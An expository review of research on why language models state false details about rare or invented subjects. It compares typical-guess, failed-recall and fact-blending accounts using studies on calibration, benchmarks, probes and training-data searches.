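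Kalai and colleagues also explain why pretraining should produce calibrated models. If a model is miscalibrated, multiplying the probabilities of all the statements it considers likely by some common factor would reduce its prediction penalty. Training that has settled at a minimum should already have made this change. Their main evidence comes from GPT-4, a 2023 OpenAI model, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning.

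### Equal error rates, different details

The bound sets a minimum on how often a model errs but doesn't restrict which false statements it makes. Kalai and Vempala describe a calibrated model that errs at close to the minimum rate by choosing unseen statements completely at random, so its errors are neither typical nor borrowed from other subjects.

Two more realistic models assign probabilities to the four Dutch universities in different ways. The first always uses the overall shares, which are 40% for Leiden, 25% for Utrecht, 20% for Groningen and 15% for Amsterdam. The second finds the famous botanist who most resembles the person, then gives 40% to that botanist's university and 20% to each of the other three. If the borrowed university is right 40% of the time, both models are calibrated. When they answer by drawing at random from their own probabilities, the first is wrong 71.5% of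 the time and the second 72%. A model that guesses what is typical can therefore have almost the same error rate as one that borrows from a donor.

The bound is therefore compatible with blending, and it supports the typical-guess account only by showing that a model can err without any interference between stored facts. The comparison also suggests a more useful question, which is whether models assign borrowed details only as much probability as their accuracy justifies. If a similar botanist's university is the right answer 40% of the time and a model assigns it a probability of 90%, the model is miscalibrated, and good prediction cannot explain the extra confidence.

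### A test with film facts

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested how closely actual error rates follow the bound. They took 20,000 facts from the film database IMDb, each a sequence of an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. They varied how often each fact was repeated, drew 5,000 training examples, and built bigram models, which choose each item based only on the previous one. Each model then generated 5,000 sequences. Any sequence that matched none of the 20,000 facts counted as a hallucination.

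The hallucination rate rose with the share of facts seen once. Miao and Kearns then gave some training examples extra weight, which left that share unchanged but made the model less calibrated, and the hallucination rate fell. They report that the rate also rose with the share of facts seen once when they put facts into the prompts of large language models. The theorem needs no experimental confirmation, but the test is useful because it shows that a real error rate can move with the theorem's minimum and not just stay above it.

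Every neighbouring pair in these bigram models' output comes from the training examples, so a false sequence consists of true pairs from different films. After "science fiction", the model picks a year from all the science fiction films in its training set, according to how often each year follows that genre. If the year is wrong, it is a typical guess. But suppose Zendaya appears in only two training examples, for *Dune: Part Two* and *Challengers*. A sequence that begins with her co-star in *Dune: Part Two* may continue with the title and director of *Challengers*, in which case both false details come from one identifiable film. Miao and Kearns's count does not distinguish this kind of error from a typical guess, and neither does the bound.

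### Why models answer at all

Not every model has to make false statements. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program that gave stored answers to a fixed list of questions and said "I don't know" to everything else would never hallucinate. Developers also train models further after pretraining, partly to reduce false statements. To explain why models still make them, Kalai and colleagues look at how developers measure progress.

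Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so any guess that might be right, even a birthday guess with one chance in 365, has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Of ten widely used tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale and may give "I don't know" a lower score than a fair answer containing hallucinations.

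"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a confidence threshold t in each question and deducting t ÷ (1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With a threshold of 50%, a wrong answer loses one point. A model that is 40% confident in "Leiden" can then expect 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 points for answering, so it does better to say that it doesn't know, which scores zero. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points and the expected score for answering is −5.

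The argument is plausible, but it rests on a simple proof and a survey of tests. Kalai and colleagues did not train models under different grading rules and compare the results. The argument is also better at explaining why models answer at all than which answer they give. Right-or-wrong grading favours the most probable answer. In the university example, always answering "Leiden" is right 40% of the time, while choosing universities at random in proportion to their overall shares is right 28.5% of the time. A model that knows only those shares should therefore learn to give the most common answer every time. If its best information is a similar botanist's university, the same grading favours giving that university instead.

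### Things that do not exist

If a subject is invented, a model's wrong answer about it cannot be a failure to recall a fact. In *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) built a test of over 60,000 invented subjects by recombining parts of real names. "Nuclear chemistry" became "entermolecule chemistry", and other names include "Battle for Wagner" and a conference called "Methods in Intelligent Human". They discarded any name that appeared in Dolma, a text collection of more than two trillion tokens. The set includes medical and legal terms, festivals, elections and accidents, but no people.

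The researchers asked models whether each thing exists, what it is, and when and where it happened or began. A second model judged whether the first had held back from answering or had given information as if the thing were real. The table shows the percentage of replies that gave such information for a sample of 1,200 invented events, works and places.

| Model | Does it exist? | What is it? | When? | Where? |
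|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7 | 8 | 1 | 4 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 86 | 77 | 85 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning effort | 5 | 62 | 56 | 80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29 | 29 | 33 | 36 |

The wording of the question strongly affects the answer. GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, rarely accepted that an invented thing existed when asked directly, but it gave locations for four out of five invented things when the question assumed they existed. This fits the idea that models produce the kind of answer a question calls for. Llama's low rates are less impressive than they look, because the models that most often declined to answer about invented names also tended to decline about real ones. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and Jung and Gonen note that commercial products with web search often do better.

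Jung and Gonen also compared the invented names with real ones that appeared at most 15 times in Dolma. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and kind of name, the rate at which models declined to answer about invented names had a correlation of 0.76 with the rate for rare names and 0.32 with the rate for common names. Models apparently treat rare subjects much like invented ones, as we would expect if the typical-guess account is right. But the comparison covers only whether a model answers, so it doesn't show whether answers about rare and invented subjects have the same source.

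The content of the answers could help distinguish between the accounts, but Jung and Gonen didn't trace where it came from. When asked about a made-up "Delta Air train crash", Gemma placed it in North Tarrytown, New York, while a Mistral model described a 2017 collision involving a Delta shuttle train at Los Angeles airport. The Mistral answer seems to follow the parts of the name rather than the places where train crashes are most common, since airlines are associated with airports. Two answers are too few to establish a pattern.

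Some models also turned to similar subjects openly, for example by treating the invented name as a misspelling of a real one. Jung and Gonen examined 64 replies that the judge had counted as abstentions. They found specific claims about related things in 23, and 11 of those 23 contained false information. Models can therefore still turn to similar subjects even after detecting that they have no answer.

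The invented names were assembled from pieces of real ones, which limits what even a full analysis could show. Such names will resemble several real things, so a model's answers may not show how it would treat a less suggestive name. Asked about an invented "Polish Amarante municipal election", a model could answer "Poland" from a reasonable reading of the first word, or "Portugal" because there is a real town called Amarante there. Neither answer would require the model to borrow facts from a particular election.

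### Invented people and excess confidence

Zucchet and colleagues ran a better test of pure typical guessing, because they knew the exact frequency of every birthplace and employer in the training data. They asked their model about 16,000 invented people who were absent from training. If the model's probabilities had matched the overall frequencies, its average penalty would have been the lowest possible without information about the individual, like the 1.90 bits in the university example. Its penalty was higher because it was overconfident about particular wrong values.

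This overconfidence began only when the model started to learn about individuals, so typical guessing describes the model's behavior accurately before then and less accurately afterwards, even for people who weren't in its training data. Learning to connect names with particular values seems to make the model connect unfamiliar names with particular values too.

The result counts against the strict typical-guess account but does not establish blending. Zucchet and colleagues left to future work the questions of which people in the training data shape predictions for a new person, and what kind of similarity matters. They do suggest, in line with the shared-store argument, that storing more people in a memory of fixed size would make a new name harder to distinguish from the stored ones. The network might instead respond to a new name more or less arbitrarily, giving a confident answer that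 can't be traced to any particular person.

In this artificial population, no fact about a person can be derived from any other fact. Two people with similar names are no more likely to share an employer than any other two people, so borrowing has no benefit. Real botanists from the same country and period have much in common, so borrowing is more likely in commercial models than in this experiment.

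A defender of typical guessing could reply that the setup encourages overconfidence. The model read about the same people repeatedly, and nothing in training penalised it for confident predictions about people it hadn't seen. A model trained on the web constantly sees new names, and training penalises it for each bad guess. Zucchet and colleagues partly addressed this by gradually increasing the number of people in training, and the excess confidence hardly changed. They did this only in small models, though, and it is unclear how much continual exposure to new names would reduce overconfidence in a large one.

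One run in the same experiments comes closer to the case of rare subjects. In it, 8,000 "celebrities" each appeared eight times as often as each of the other 120,000 people. The model answered confidently and correctly about the celebrities and got about half of the answers right for everyone else. Its wrong answers about the others could have shown whether such errors follow the overall frequencies or the lives of particular celebrities, but Zucchet and colleagues used the run to study how further training affects existing knowledge.

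### Signals for known and unknown names

Zucchet and colleagues' model was less confident about new people than about those it had learned, so its probabilities were a partial sign of whether it knew someone. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for such signs inside larger models, mainly Google's Gemma 2. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal values into many directions, each active only occasionally. Some directions were active when the model recognised a name, and others when it did not. The same directions separated known from unknown athletes, films, songs and cities.

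When the researchers strengthened the signal for unknown names, the chat version of the model refused questions about subjects it knew. Strengthening the signal for known names made it invent answers to questions it would otherwise have refused. The researchers had found these signals in the version without chat training, which suggests that chat training used a distinction the model had already learned.

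The signals also affected the attention heads that carry a subject's attributes from its name to the place where the model writes its answer. For an unknown subject, the answer could then depend mostly on the parts of the network that respond to the type of question, which could produce the typical guesses we would expect from Chughtai and colleagues' analysis. But Ferrando and colleagues did not check whether the invented details matched the overall frequencies or facts about similar subjects.

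In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic found a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Internal features that lead to a refusal are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. When asked which sport a made-up person named Michael Batkin plays, the model declined to answer, but when the researchers artificially suppressed the refusal, it answered chess. This mechanism could fail for rare subjects in particular, if the model recognizes a name well enough to switch off the refusal but has stored few facts about the subject.

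They suspect that something similar happened when they asked Claude for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. Claude named a 2012 paper on image recognition by three other researchers in his field, as the blending account would predict. But the paper is also one of the best known in that field, so a model that guessed what was typical could have chosen it too.

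## The case for failed recall

According to the failed-recall account, a model that wrongly places Geertje Hollema in Leiden may still have the correct answer, Groningen, stored in its parameters. This matters in practice because fixing a missing fact requires more training text or a larger model, while a stored fact needs only a better way to retrieve it.

Researchers cannot look up a fact in a model's parameters, so they look for the right answer in other ways. They ask the same question many times, reword it, examine the model's internal values, or let the model write out some reasoning first. If they find the right answer, they conclude that the model had already stored the fact.

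That conclusion can be wrong, because guessing also produces right answers. A model with no stored facts about Hollema that guesses according to the overall shares of Dutch botanists will name Groningen 20% of the time. The probability that it names Groningen at least once in ten attempts is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. Birthdays are harder to guess. A model guessing evenly among 365 dates has a 3% chance of finding the right one in ten attempts, though the chance rises to 94% in a thousand. An occasional right answer is therefore good evidence of a stored fact only when the answer is hard to guess.

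### Completing the page and answering the question

Calderon and colleagues compared storage with recall directly by testing 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A fact counts as stored if the model can reproduce it either by continuing the Wikipedia text from just before the answer or by answering a question placed after that text. It counts as recalled if the model can answer four questions without the text. For Hollema, two questions would ask where she studied, in different wordings, and two would give the university and some identifying details and ask for her name. The model answers each question eight times, and more than half of the gradable answers must be right.

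The table gives the percentage of facts in each group for four of the models. It leaves out the facts, at most 1%, that a model got right only by reasoning although it had failed the storage test.

| Model | Not stored | Stored, not recalled | Recalled only with reasoning | Recalled directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 1.6 | 10.9 | 14.9 | 72.2 |
| GPT-5 | 4.0 | 12.2 | 21.5 | 61.6 |
| Gemma3-27B | 23.1 | 31.6 | 8.6 | 36.2 |
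| Gemma3-1B | 85.2 | 13.0 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

The breakdown by rarity is the best evidence for the failed-recall account. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least-viewed and most-viewed fifths of the pages. Gemini-3-Pro had stored 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones, a small difference. Without reasoning, it recalled 63.3% of the rare facts it had stored and 84.6% of the popular ones. So of every 100 rare facts, the model recalled about 60, had stored another 35 but could not recall them, and lacked only five or six. If the test measures what it is meant to, about six in seven of the model's failures on rare facts were failures to recall something it had stored.

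The test for storage is easier to pass than the test for recall, though. A fact counts as stored if the model succeeds at one of two tasks, but it counts as recalled only if the model answers all four questions correctly. A model that can say where Hollema studied but can't name her from a description fails the recall test, even though it would write a correct biography. In the larger models, 40–50% of the failures were only on reversed questions like this one. Only the remaining half or so are the kind that puts a false detail into an answer.

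The storage test may also overestimate how many facts a model has stored. Its texts average 116 words, and a text that long about a botanist's life narrows down where she could have studied. Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude facts that a reader could guess, and Gemma3-1B reproduced only 14% of the facts from the same texts, so most of the answers aren't obvious from the context. But a stronger model is also better at guessing, so some of what looks like storage in Gemini-3-Pro may be inference from the text.

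A "rare" subject here is one whose Wikipedia page gets few visitors. Many of the subjects in Zhao, Goyal and colleagues' test had no Wikipedia page, and a model may well have stored much less about those.

### Right answers that models never write

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, looked for stored facts inside three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They define knowledge as the ability to rank answers. For each question, they pair every right answer with every wrong one and calculate

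K = pairs in which the right answer scores higher ÷ all pairs

The score can come from the model's output, such as the probability that it writes the answer. It can also come from a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal values to tell right answers from wrong ones. If K is higher with the probe than with any output-based score, the model holds knowledge that it doesn't express.

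One of their questions was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" 1%. The two right answers ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and four wrong ones form eight right-wrong pairs. The model's probabilities ranked three pairs correctly, so K was 0.375, while the probe ranked all eight correctly.

The full test had about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. Gekhman and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers to each question and added the right answer if it was not among them. On average, K was 40% higher with the probe than with the best output-based score, but the gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. All 1,000 sampled answers were wrong for 56% of the questions. For 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had never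 produced it. The share was 7.2% when counting only those questions where the model also gave the right answer a probability below 1%.

Some of these cases could be luck. The 9% is about one in six of the questions on which every sampled answer was wrong. A random ranking would put the right answer first one time in five with four wrong candidates, as in the Volvo example, and one time in 51 with 50. Luck can't explain the whole result, since the probe beat every output-based score in all twelve combinations of model and type of fact. But a probe might pick a person's husband from a list because his nationality and age fit, without the model having stored the marriage.

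The probe failed to rank the right answer first for most of the questions that the model got wrong 1,000 times. So even if we accept every apparent case, hidden knowledge seems to explain only a minority of such errors in models of this size. The researchers chose the questions by type of fact, not rarity, so the result doesn't show whether failed recall is more common for little-known subjects.

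### Errors that rewording removes

Rewording a question needs no access to a model's internal values. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) use it to divide confident wrong answers into two types. They asked Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B factual questions in up to 30 equivalent wordings, with several instructions and five settings for how randomly the model chooses its words. They call an error a "confabulation" if it persists under every variation and a "semantic illusion" if at least one variation brings out the right answer.

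The second name comes from psychology. When people are asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many answer "two", although they know the ark was Noah's. Kim and colleagues suggest that models make a similar mistake when associations in the wording of a question make a wrong answer seem to fit and override the stored fact. They attribute confabulations, by contrast, to facts that the model lacks or can't retrieve.

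With ten wordings per question, 62% of the wrong answers were semantic illusions, 36% were confabulations, and in the remaining 2% the model expressed doubt under some variation. Existing correction methods based on a model's uncertainty corrected 29.5% of the semantic illusions they detected but only 3.9% of the confabulations. Existing methods that supply outside information corrected about 20% of the confabulations.

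Nearly two-thirds of the questions that models get wrong count as semantic illusions, but a single correct answer is enough to qualify, so this doesn't show that the models have stored the answers. Gemma answered the typical semantic illusion correctly in 17% of the wordings, and Llama in 13%. A pure guesser would name Groningen, one of four plausible answers, more often than that. Most factual questions have more than four plausible answers, so guessing is unlikely to explain all of these successes, but it could explain some. The classification also can't confirm that an association misled the model, because it depends only on whether some variation fixed the error.

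Confabulations are also unclear evidence that a model lacks a fact. Kim and colleagues treat the number of confabulations as an upper limit on the facts that a model cannot reach, because an untried wording might still bring out the answer. When they told the model it could say "I don't know", confabulations fell from 36% to 4% of wrong answers, and answers in which the model expressed doubt made up nearly all of the difference. Many persistent errors therefore seem to be guesses that the model will abandon if the prompt allows it.

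Calderon and colleagues found no significant effect of wording in 104 comparisons, which seems to contradict this. But they compared overall success with two wordings, and a change of wording can correct some answers and make others wrong without changing the total.

### Why that wrong answer?

Failed recall explains why "Groningen" is missing from Hollema's biography, but not why the model wrote "Leiden" instead of "Utrecht". The wrong answer must come from something else, which may be a donor. In the Volvo example from *Inside-Out*, the probe's ranking suggests that the model had stored the right manufacturer, but the answer it favoured was true of an engine with the same name. A single error can therefore involve both failed recall and a detail that belongs to something else.

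Interference can even cause recall to fail. In the earlier illustration of a shared store, Groningen was still stored when a famous colleague's fact outscored it, and a test like Calderon and colleagues' might well have found it. Evidence that a model has stored the right answer therefore does not count against blending. It counts more against the strict typical-guess account, on which the model has no information about the individual, although a strong general tendency could also outweigh a weak stored fact.

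Failed recall is a separate explanation only if the model would fail to recall the fact when asked, even without a competing fact. In that case, removing the famous colleague from the training text might stop the model from answering "Leiden", but it would probably give another wrong answer instead of the correct one, "Groningen".

### What extra reasoning should do

Many current models can write out reasoning before they answer. The three accounts differ on how this should affect errors on rare subjects.

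| Account | Effect on right answers | Wrong answers that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Failed recall | More of them, mainly where the model has stored the fact | No particular prediction |
| Typical guess | Few more, unless the reasoning turns up a clue such as a home town | Closer to what is most common |
| Blending | More if the reasoning brings out the subject's own facts, fewer if it brings out a donor's | Often true of similar subjects, including any named in the reasoning |

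The evidence in the first column so far favours failed recall. Calderon and colleagues found that in models specially trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that the models had stored but could not recall directly, and only 5–20% of those they had not stored. These models also became more consistent, giving the right answer in a larger share of their attempts, so they were not just making more varied guesses. Gemma models that reasoned only because they were prompted to became less consistent.

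Reasoning raised Gemini-3-Pro's recall of stored facts by 20.1 percentage points for rare pages and 11.3 for popular ones. Calderon and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps most where recall is weakest. But the rare pages also had more failures to correct, and reasoning corrected a smaller share of them. It recovered about 55% of the rare facts that the model had failed to recall directly, compared with 73% of the popular ones.

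Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, found that reasoning models do not by default retrieve facts stored in their parameters as well as they could, and that further training with rewards for correct answers improves retrieval. A fact that a model misses after reasoning may therefore still be in its parameters, and better reasoning might recover it.

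In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) investigated why reasoning helps with questions that need no deduction. They gave three models 2,000 short factual questions, with reasoning on and off, and counted how many each model answered correctly at least once in up to 100 attempts. Every model answered more questions with reasoning, in some cases nearly twice as many.

Part of the benefit came from extra computation alone. The researchers replaced the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the sentence "Let me think", repeated to the same length. Its accuracy on a single attempt rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on one set of questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on the other. A single copy of the sentence helped less. The improvement is hard to explain if the model was only guessing what is typical, since the filler contains no clues.

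The rest came from related facts. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts the model had mentioned while reasoning, removed any that gave away the answer, and supplied the others as context with reasoning switched off. The model did considerably better with these facts than with meaningless text of similar length. For example, when asked for the tenth king of Nepal, it gave the right name after reading a list of the first nine, but named the seventh when filler replaced the list.

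That wrong answer is true of a very similar subject, as the blending account would predict, but few other kinds of mistake are possible with a list of kings. The experiment also shows how a donor could enter through the reasoning, since facts about neighbouring subjects affect the final answer. When every fact in the reasoning was correct, 71.1% of the final answers on the second set of questions were right, compared with 32.2% when at least one fact was false. Much of this gap arises because hard questions produce both kinds of error, but a smaller gap remained when the researchers compared attempts at the same question. They did not check whether the wrong answers were true of subjects that the model had mentioned in its reasoning.

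## Do the false details belong to other real subjects?

If the false details in Geertje Hollema's biography belong to other botanists, a search of the model's training text should find them in statements about those botanists. Most developers do not publish this text, so such a search is often impossible. Even when it is possible, finding "Leiden" in a statement about another botanist does not show that the model took the detail from there. Most searches so far have not gone nearly far enough to find even such a match.

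### Searching the training text

Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025), in *HALOGEN*, gave 14 language models 10,923 prompts in nine areas, including programming, biographies and scientific references. They checked about 150,000 answers automatically and then tried to trace some of the errors. The models all date from 2024 or earlier, so the error rates are out of date, but the method of tracing is still useful. It sorts errors into three types:

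- Type A: the correct fact is in the training text, but the model gave a wrong one.
- Type B: the wrong statement is in the training text, either as a plain falsehood or as something that was true only in its original context.
- Type C: neither the correct fact nor the wrong one is there, and the model over-generalised.

An error can be both type A and type B. A collection of web pages might include news articles reporting that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii and conspiracy sites claiming he was born in Kenya.

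Types A, B and C depend only on what the training text contains, so they don't correspond exactly to failed recall, blending and guessing. If an encyclopedia in the training text says that Hollema studied at Groningen, "Leiden" is a type A error whatever made the model write it. If a web page falsely says that she studied at Leiden, a model that repeats this makes a type B error without blending anything. If the text never mentions her education, a "Leiden" that the model takes from a famous colleague may be classed as type C, along with typical guesses.

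For the most detailed search, Ravichander and colleagues asked models to write Python programs that answered questions from the forum Stack Overflow. They checked every package (a bundle of ready-made code) that the programs imported against the main public index of Python packages, and counted unlisted names as hallucinations. They then searched a large collection of text for these names.

| Model | Text searched | Names not in the index | Names found in the text |
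|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo | Dolma | 73 | 28 (38%) |
| Llama-2-7B | C4 | 53 | 23 (43%) |
| Llama-2-13B | C4 | 58 | 26 (45%) |
| Llama-2-70B | C4 | 61 | 31 (51%) |
| Llama-3-8B | C4 | 30 | 18 (60%) |
| Llama-3-70B | C4 | 29 | 21 (72%) |
| GPT-3.5 | OpenWebText | 38 | 16 (42%) |
| GPT-4 | OpenWebText | 25 | 13 (52%) |

Only OLMo's developers had published their training text. For the other models, Ravichander and colleagues substituted public web collections such as C4, but a model's training text may include names missing from C4 or omit pages that C4 contains. The counts are also small. If the 29 names from Llama-3-70B are a random sample of its errors, 21 matches are compatible with a true share between about 54% and 85%.

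Ravichander and colleagues also looked at where five of the matched names from each model occurred. Some were functions or classes inside another package, which is close to blending, since the model had treated part of a real package as a separate package. Others were files from a single project, abandoned packages, or names from programs in other languages.

Some names refer to packages that the index lists under a different name, and these may not be errors. For example, a correct program can import "win32com", although the package that supplies it is listed as "pywin32". Five examples from Llama-3-70B, which had the highest share of matches, include the real names "pythoncom", "moveit_commander" and "turtlebot3_msgs". The last two belong to a robotics system that distributes its packages separately. A fourth example, "yourapp", is a typical placeholder in programming tutorials, so it has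 no particular source.

### Why a match needs a chance rate

One of the names from Llama-2-13B was "container". Any large collection of web pages includes that word, so finding it there doesn't show that the model learned to misuse it from those pages. To interpret the share of names found, we need the chance rate, which is how often a false detail would match something by coincidence.

Suppose 72% of a model's false names appear in a collection, but 60% of equally plausible names unconnected to the model would appear there too. If a share d of the false names really has a source in the text and the rest appear there only at the chance rate, then d + (1 − d) × 0.6 = 0.72, so d is 30%. If the chance rate were 72%, d would be zero. Ravichander and colleagues give no chance rate for the packages, so the table could reflect many real sources or very few.

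The rate depends heavily on what counts as a match, as two smaller searches in the same study illustrate. One covered errors that models introduced when rewriting texts in simpler language. Of the 49 samples with a checkable wrong term, 65% had one that appeared in the pretraining data. The other search covered outside facts that OLMo added to summaries of news articles. Ravichander and colleagues read ten relevant training documents for each of about 20 such facts and found support for none of them. Whole statements are harder to match than single words, and a search of only ten documents may miss support that exists elsewhere in the data.

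Testing the blending account requires searching the training text for a different botanist who studied at Leiden, then checking whether botanists chosen at random would have matched the false details as often. A search for the word "Leiden" alone would certainly find it, whether or not the model had blended facts. A search for the statement that Hollema studied at Leiden should find nothing, because the statement is false.

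A related weakness affects Sun and colleagues' count of how often a fragment of the prompt and OLMo's false output appeared in the same document. The collection had about 400 million documents of 4,096 tokens each, long enough to mention many people and places, so a common word will appear in some of the same documents as almost any fragment. Unlike their formula, the count did not adjust for how common the output was overall.

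### Senators and impossible meetings

Two other case studies in *HALOGEN* concern people. In the first, the prompts asked whether any US senator had represented a certain state and attended a certain college. The right answer was always no, but models often said yes and gave a senator the wrong education. Ravichander and colleagues examined 500 instances for five Llama models and OLMo. For the Llama models, C4 commonly contained a Wikipedia article with the senator's real university, so these are type A errors.

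A lack of published information therefore does not explain most of these mistakes. The result fits failed recall, but the model may never have stored a fact that was in its training text, and C4 is again only a stand-in for that text. The result is even weaker evidence about donors, because the prompt named a college. A model that had already answered yes could attach that college to a senator from the right state. Senators are also much better documented than the subjects the blending account is meant to cover.

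For the second study, Ravichander and colleagues paired well-known people whose lives did not overlap, such as Friedrich Nietzsche and James Watt, and asked models about each pair's famous meeting. GPT-4 accepted the false premise for almost none of the pairs, but OLMo described a meeting for about two-thirds of them. The researchers took 100 invented meetings from each of three models and searched for documents that contained both names. They found few, so the models had probably not read false reports of these meetings.

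This makes one kind of source unlikely, but blending would involve a different kind. A false account of Nietzsche meeting Watt might take its setting from a real meeting between Nietzsche and Richard Wagner. Checking this would require tracing the place, the year and the topic of conversation separately, but this search used only the two names and their birth and death dates. *HALOGEN* also includes prompts for 682 biographies, the closest match to Hollema's case, but its case studies do not trace the errors in those biographies.

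### Are wrong answers better known than right ones?

The blending account says that donors are better documented than the subject. Researchers who can't search the training text can still test the related idea that wrong answers tend to be more popular than right ones. In *Popular but Wrong*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) asked six models who directed films, who performed songs and where basketball players were born. They measured an answer's popularity by how many language editions of Wikipedia have a page about it.

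When a 2023 version of ChatGPT answered wrongly, its answer was better known than the right one in roughly 40% to 70% of cases, depending on the kind of question. For the five other models, the range was 44% to 79%. Ni and colleagues conclude that models tend to fall back on familiar names, such as that of a better-known director.

| | Film directors | Song performers | Players' birthplaces |
|---|---|---|---|
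| Questions answered correctly | 94% | 72% | 35% |
| Median popularity of the right answer, when ChatGPT was right | 28 | 64 | 132 |
| Median popularity of the right answer, when ChatGPT was wrong | 21 | 31.5 | 75 |
| Median popularity of ChatGPT's wrong answer | 5 | 39 | 186 |
| Distinct answers as a share of all wrong answers | 79% | 82% | 13% |

For films, the wrong director was typically much less well known than the right one. For birthplaces, the difference was large and in the expected direction.

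Ni and colleagues compare the popularity of each wrong answer with that of the right one, but this comparison also needs a chance rate, which they don't report. If ChatGPT had answered each question with a random director from the same list, the wrong director would have been more popular than the right one about half the time, ignoring ties. The real chance rate is probably higher. The right answers to the questions ChatGPT missed were less popular than the right answers to the others, so a random director from the list would usually be more popular than them. A share between 40% and 70% could therefore be below, at or somewhat above chance.

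For birthplaces, where the shares are highest, the typical-guess account predicts the result at least as well as blending does. Ni and colleagues had every model choose its most probable next word at each step, so a model that had learned only which cities produce many basketball players would name one of the largest every time. A large city is also more popular than most players' real birthplaces. ChatGPT's 8,667 wrong birthplaces included only about 1,150 different cities, so it named each one seven or eight times on average. Some repetition is unavoidable because there are fewer cities than players, but the pattern looks more like ChatGPT reusing a few standard answers than borrowing from thousands of separate players.

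Ni and colleagues measured the popularity of the detail, such as a city, but the blending account concerns the popularity of the donor, such as another player born in that city. Leiden being better known than Groningen would not show that any botanist who studied at Leiden is better known than Hollema. A famous player from a small town would be a good donor for a false birthplace, but this study would count that birthplace as an unpopular answer.

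Some wrong answers may have come from the subject's own page. In 20% to 40% of ChatGPT's errors, the wrong answer appeared with the subject in more Wikipedia documents than the right answer did. This was less common in the five other models, at 5% to 16% of errors for films and songs. Ni and colleagues suggest that a model might name a film's producer instead of its director, which would confuse two facts about the same film rather than bring in a fact from another subject.

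### More confidence than the answers deserve

*Popular but Wrong* also provides evidence on whether models assign false details more probability than guessing typical details would justify. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, gave the right birthplace for 4% of the basketball players, but its average confidence was 79%. A well-calibrated model that knew only the overall frequencies of birthplaces would have been about 4% confident.

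Part of that gap arises because Ni and colleagues define confidence as the average probability of the tokens in an answer. If a model is 40% sure of the first token of a city's name and certain of the other two, the average is (0.4 + 1 + 1) ÷ 3, or 80%, but the probability of the whole name is only 0.4 × 1 × 1, or 40%. The models had also been trained as chat assistants, which can make them less well calibrated. The confidence still looks too high for strict typical guessing, but we can't tell from these figures how much of the excess is real.

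Among wrong answers about films and songs, confidence rose with the number of Wikipedia documents that mentioned both the subject and the answer. For ChatGPT, the correlation was 0.50 for films and 0.66 for songs, after controlling for the popularity of the subject and the answer. For birthplaces it was only 0.04. ChatGPT was no more confident in popular wrong answers, and for films and birthplaces it was slightly less confident in them. Its excess confidence therefore seems to depend more on the answer's links with the subject than on the answer's fame. We would not expect this if the false details came from a famous but separate subject. Most of the open models, though, were somewhat more confident in popular wrong answers.

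### Famous scientists as wrong answers

A more recent experiment measures people's fame and gives the missing base rate. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* collected the profiles of 9,090 scientists who have Wikipedia pages and looked for pairs that were easy to confuse. It removed the names, turned each profile into a list of numbers and calculated the cosine between every two lists. It then reduced the scores of pairs with little information, so that two scientists would not seem alike just because both profiles were nearly empty.

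For each of the most similar pairs, Google's Gemini wrote a description that fitted both scientists, then added one fact that ruled out one of them. For example, the description might fit both Albert Einstein and Edward Witten, except that the person never received the Nobel Prize in Physics. The model under test had to choose between the two names. Four models from 2025 and 2026, each tested at two reasoning levels, answered 2,925 such questions, with error rates from 2.5% to 37.2%. When the researchers put both scientists' profiles into the prompt, six of the eight combinations of model and reasoning level made no errors, so the main difficulty was retrieving the facts.

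The researchers calculated a fame score for each scientist from the length, views and external links of their Wikipedia page. The wrong candidate was the more famous one in 61.3% of the questions. The models made fewer errors on those questions in all eight settings. The table gives one setting for each model.

| Setting | Error rate when the wrong candidate was more famous | Error rate otherwise | Share of errors that favoured the more famous candidate |
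|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low reasoning | 17.4% | 34.2% | 44.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, no reasoning | 34.7% | 41.3% | 57.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low reasoning | 1.8% | 3.5% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 8.2% | 13.5% | 49.0% |

DeepSeek's errors favoured the more famous scientist 57% of the time. Random errors would have done so 61.3% of the time, so the result points slightly away from a preference for famous people. Without that baseline, the 57% would look like such a preference. The 40% to 70% in *Popular but Wrong* might look just as different beside a baseline.

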